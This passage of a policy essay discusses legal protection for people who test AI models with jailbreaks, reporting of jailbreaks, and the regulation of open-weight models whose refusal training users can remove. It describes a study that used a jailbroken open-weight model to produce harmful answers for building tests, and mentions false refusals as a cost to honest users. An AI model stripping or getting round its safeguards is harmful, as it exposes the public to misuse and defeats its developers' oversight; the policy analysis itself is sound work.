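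Researchers also need legal protection. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and companies' promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. SB 53 protects some of a developer's employees when they report dangers, but not outsiders. A law could protect people who test in good faith, report what they find privately, and keep dangerous outputs confidential, while leaving them liable if they sell a jailbreak or use it to hurt someone. It should also bar developers from closing their accounts merely for such testing. Developers would need a way to tell registered testers from criminals, so there is good reason to involve a clearinghouse that checks identities.

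Even a good reporting system couldn't get every jailbreak fixed. A researcher might report one that several criminals already know, and the fix might not cover the next variation. But reporting is useful even when no fix lasts, because other companies and the government learn what attackers can do.

### Open-weight models

Almost every rule above depends on the developer still controlling the model. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and repair deadlines, recall orders and kill switches cannot affect their copies.

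Timm and colleagues used this to prepare their tests. They sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times to a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and used the answers that complied to decide what a harmful answer should contain. They also chose open-weight models to help grade the requests, because hosted models often refused. This is good evidence that open-weight models will respond to many requests the best-protected hosted models refuse. It is weaker evidence that the responses are dangerous, because Timm and colleagues didn't directly test whether jailbroken answers were accurate or would help an attacker.

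Strict rules for hosted models could therefore move misuse to downloaded models instead of preventing it. If a rule raised the cost of jailbreaking a hosted model to $100,000, attackers who could get the same help from a downloaded model would pay only for computers to run it. Honest customers of the hosted model would still face false refusals. This version of the argument against regulation is better because it holds even if safeguards work, as long as attackers have an equally good alternative.

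One reply is that open-weight models usually aren't as good yet. The Center for AI Safety reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. During that time, safeguards on the leading hosted models can keep the newest abilities from attackers, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with open-weight models. Defenders lose that head start if the hosted models are easy to jailbreak.

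Delay is more useful in some fields than others. A software company can fix a flaw and release an update in a few weeks, though many customers will be slow to install it. Five months isn't long enough to prepare a country for a new pathogen. Open-weight models are also catching up with hosted ones, and a rule that made sense when hosted models were well ahead may do little good once the others have caught up. Regulators should then consider relaxing restrictions that block useful work without denying attackers anything.

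Another approach is to make society harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses. The June executive order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. It also prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. To make biological weapons harder to build, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse to make dangerous sequences.

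These measures also protect against jailbroken hosted models, so they are worth taking even if strict safeguards work. But they are slow and expensive, and they work only where defenders know what to protect. A small hospital with ten-year-old equipment may remain vulnerable long after the software company has released a patch.

Governments could also limit the release of the most dangerous weights. The argument for prohibition is stronger for open-weight models because their safeguards are so easy to break. A sensible test would assess such a model after experts had removed its refusal training and retrained it for the dangerous task, since attackers can do the same. A developer could still publish the model if it had little dangerous ability to begin with, or if filtering its training data had removed that ability and retraining did not restore it. Other developers could offer a hosted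 version first and publish the weights once defenders had had time to prepare.

Existing law only partly addresses open-weight models. Article 55 makes no exception for them, and SB 53 treats publishing a model for others to copy or modify as deployment. The Center for AI Safety says that the White House first left open-weight models out of its testing framework but was planning in August to add those at the frontier. None of these rules clearly defines when a model is too dangerous to publish.

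Limits on release have serious drawbacks. Researchers, small companies and governments use open-weight models because they can study and change the models, and don't have to send private data to a large AI company. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in summer 2026 one open letter defended these models' importance, while another called for controls on the pace of AI development. A national limit also doesn't bind developers abroad. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing a model, a Chinese company might publish a similar one a few months later, so the limit might only delay the release of such models unless other countries adopted it too.

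Governments can still regulate companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. These companies can use classifiers, keep logs and close accounts, as the original developer could. Such regulation would affect attackers who can't afford the hardware for a large model or don't know how to run one, but not those who can run it themselves.

Hosted models and published weights also justify different burdens of proof. If a government wrongly allows a hosted model, it can order the developer to restrict it the next day, but it can't undo the publication of dangerous weights. A government could reasonably let developers release a hosted model with strong safeguards and a duty to repair them, but require evidence that a model is safe without safeguards before they publish its weights.
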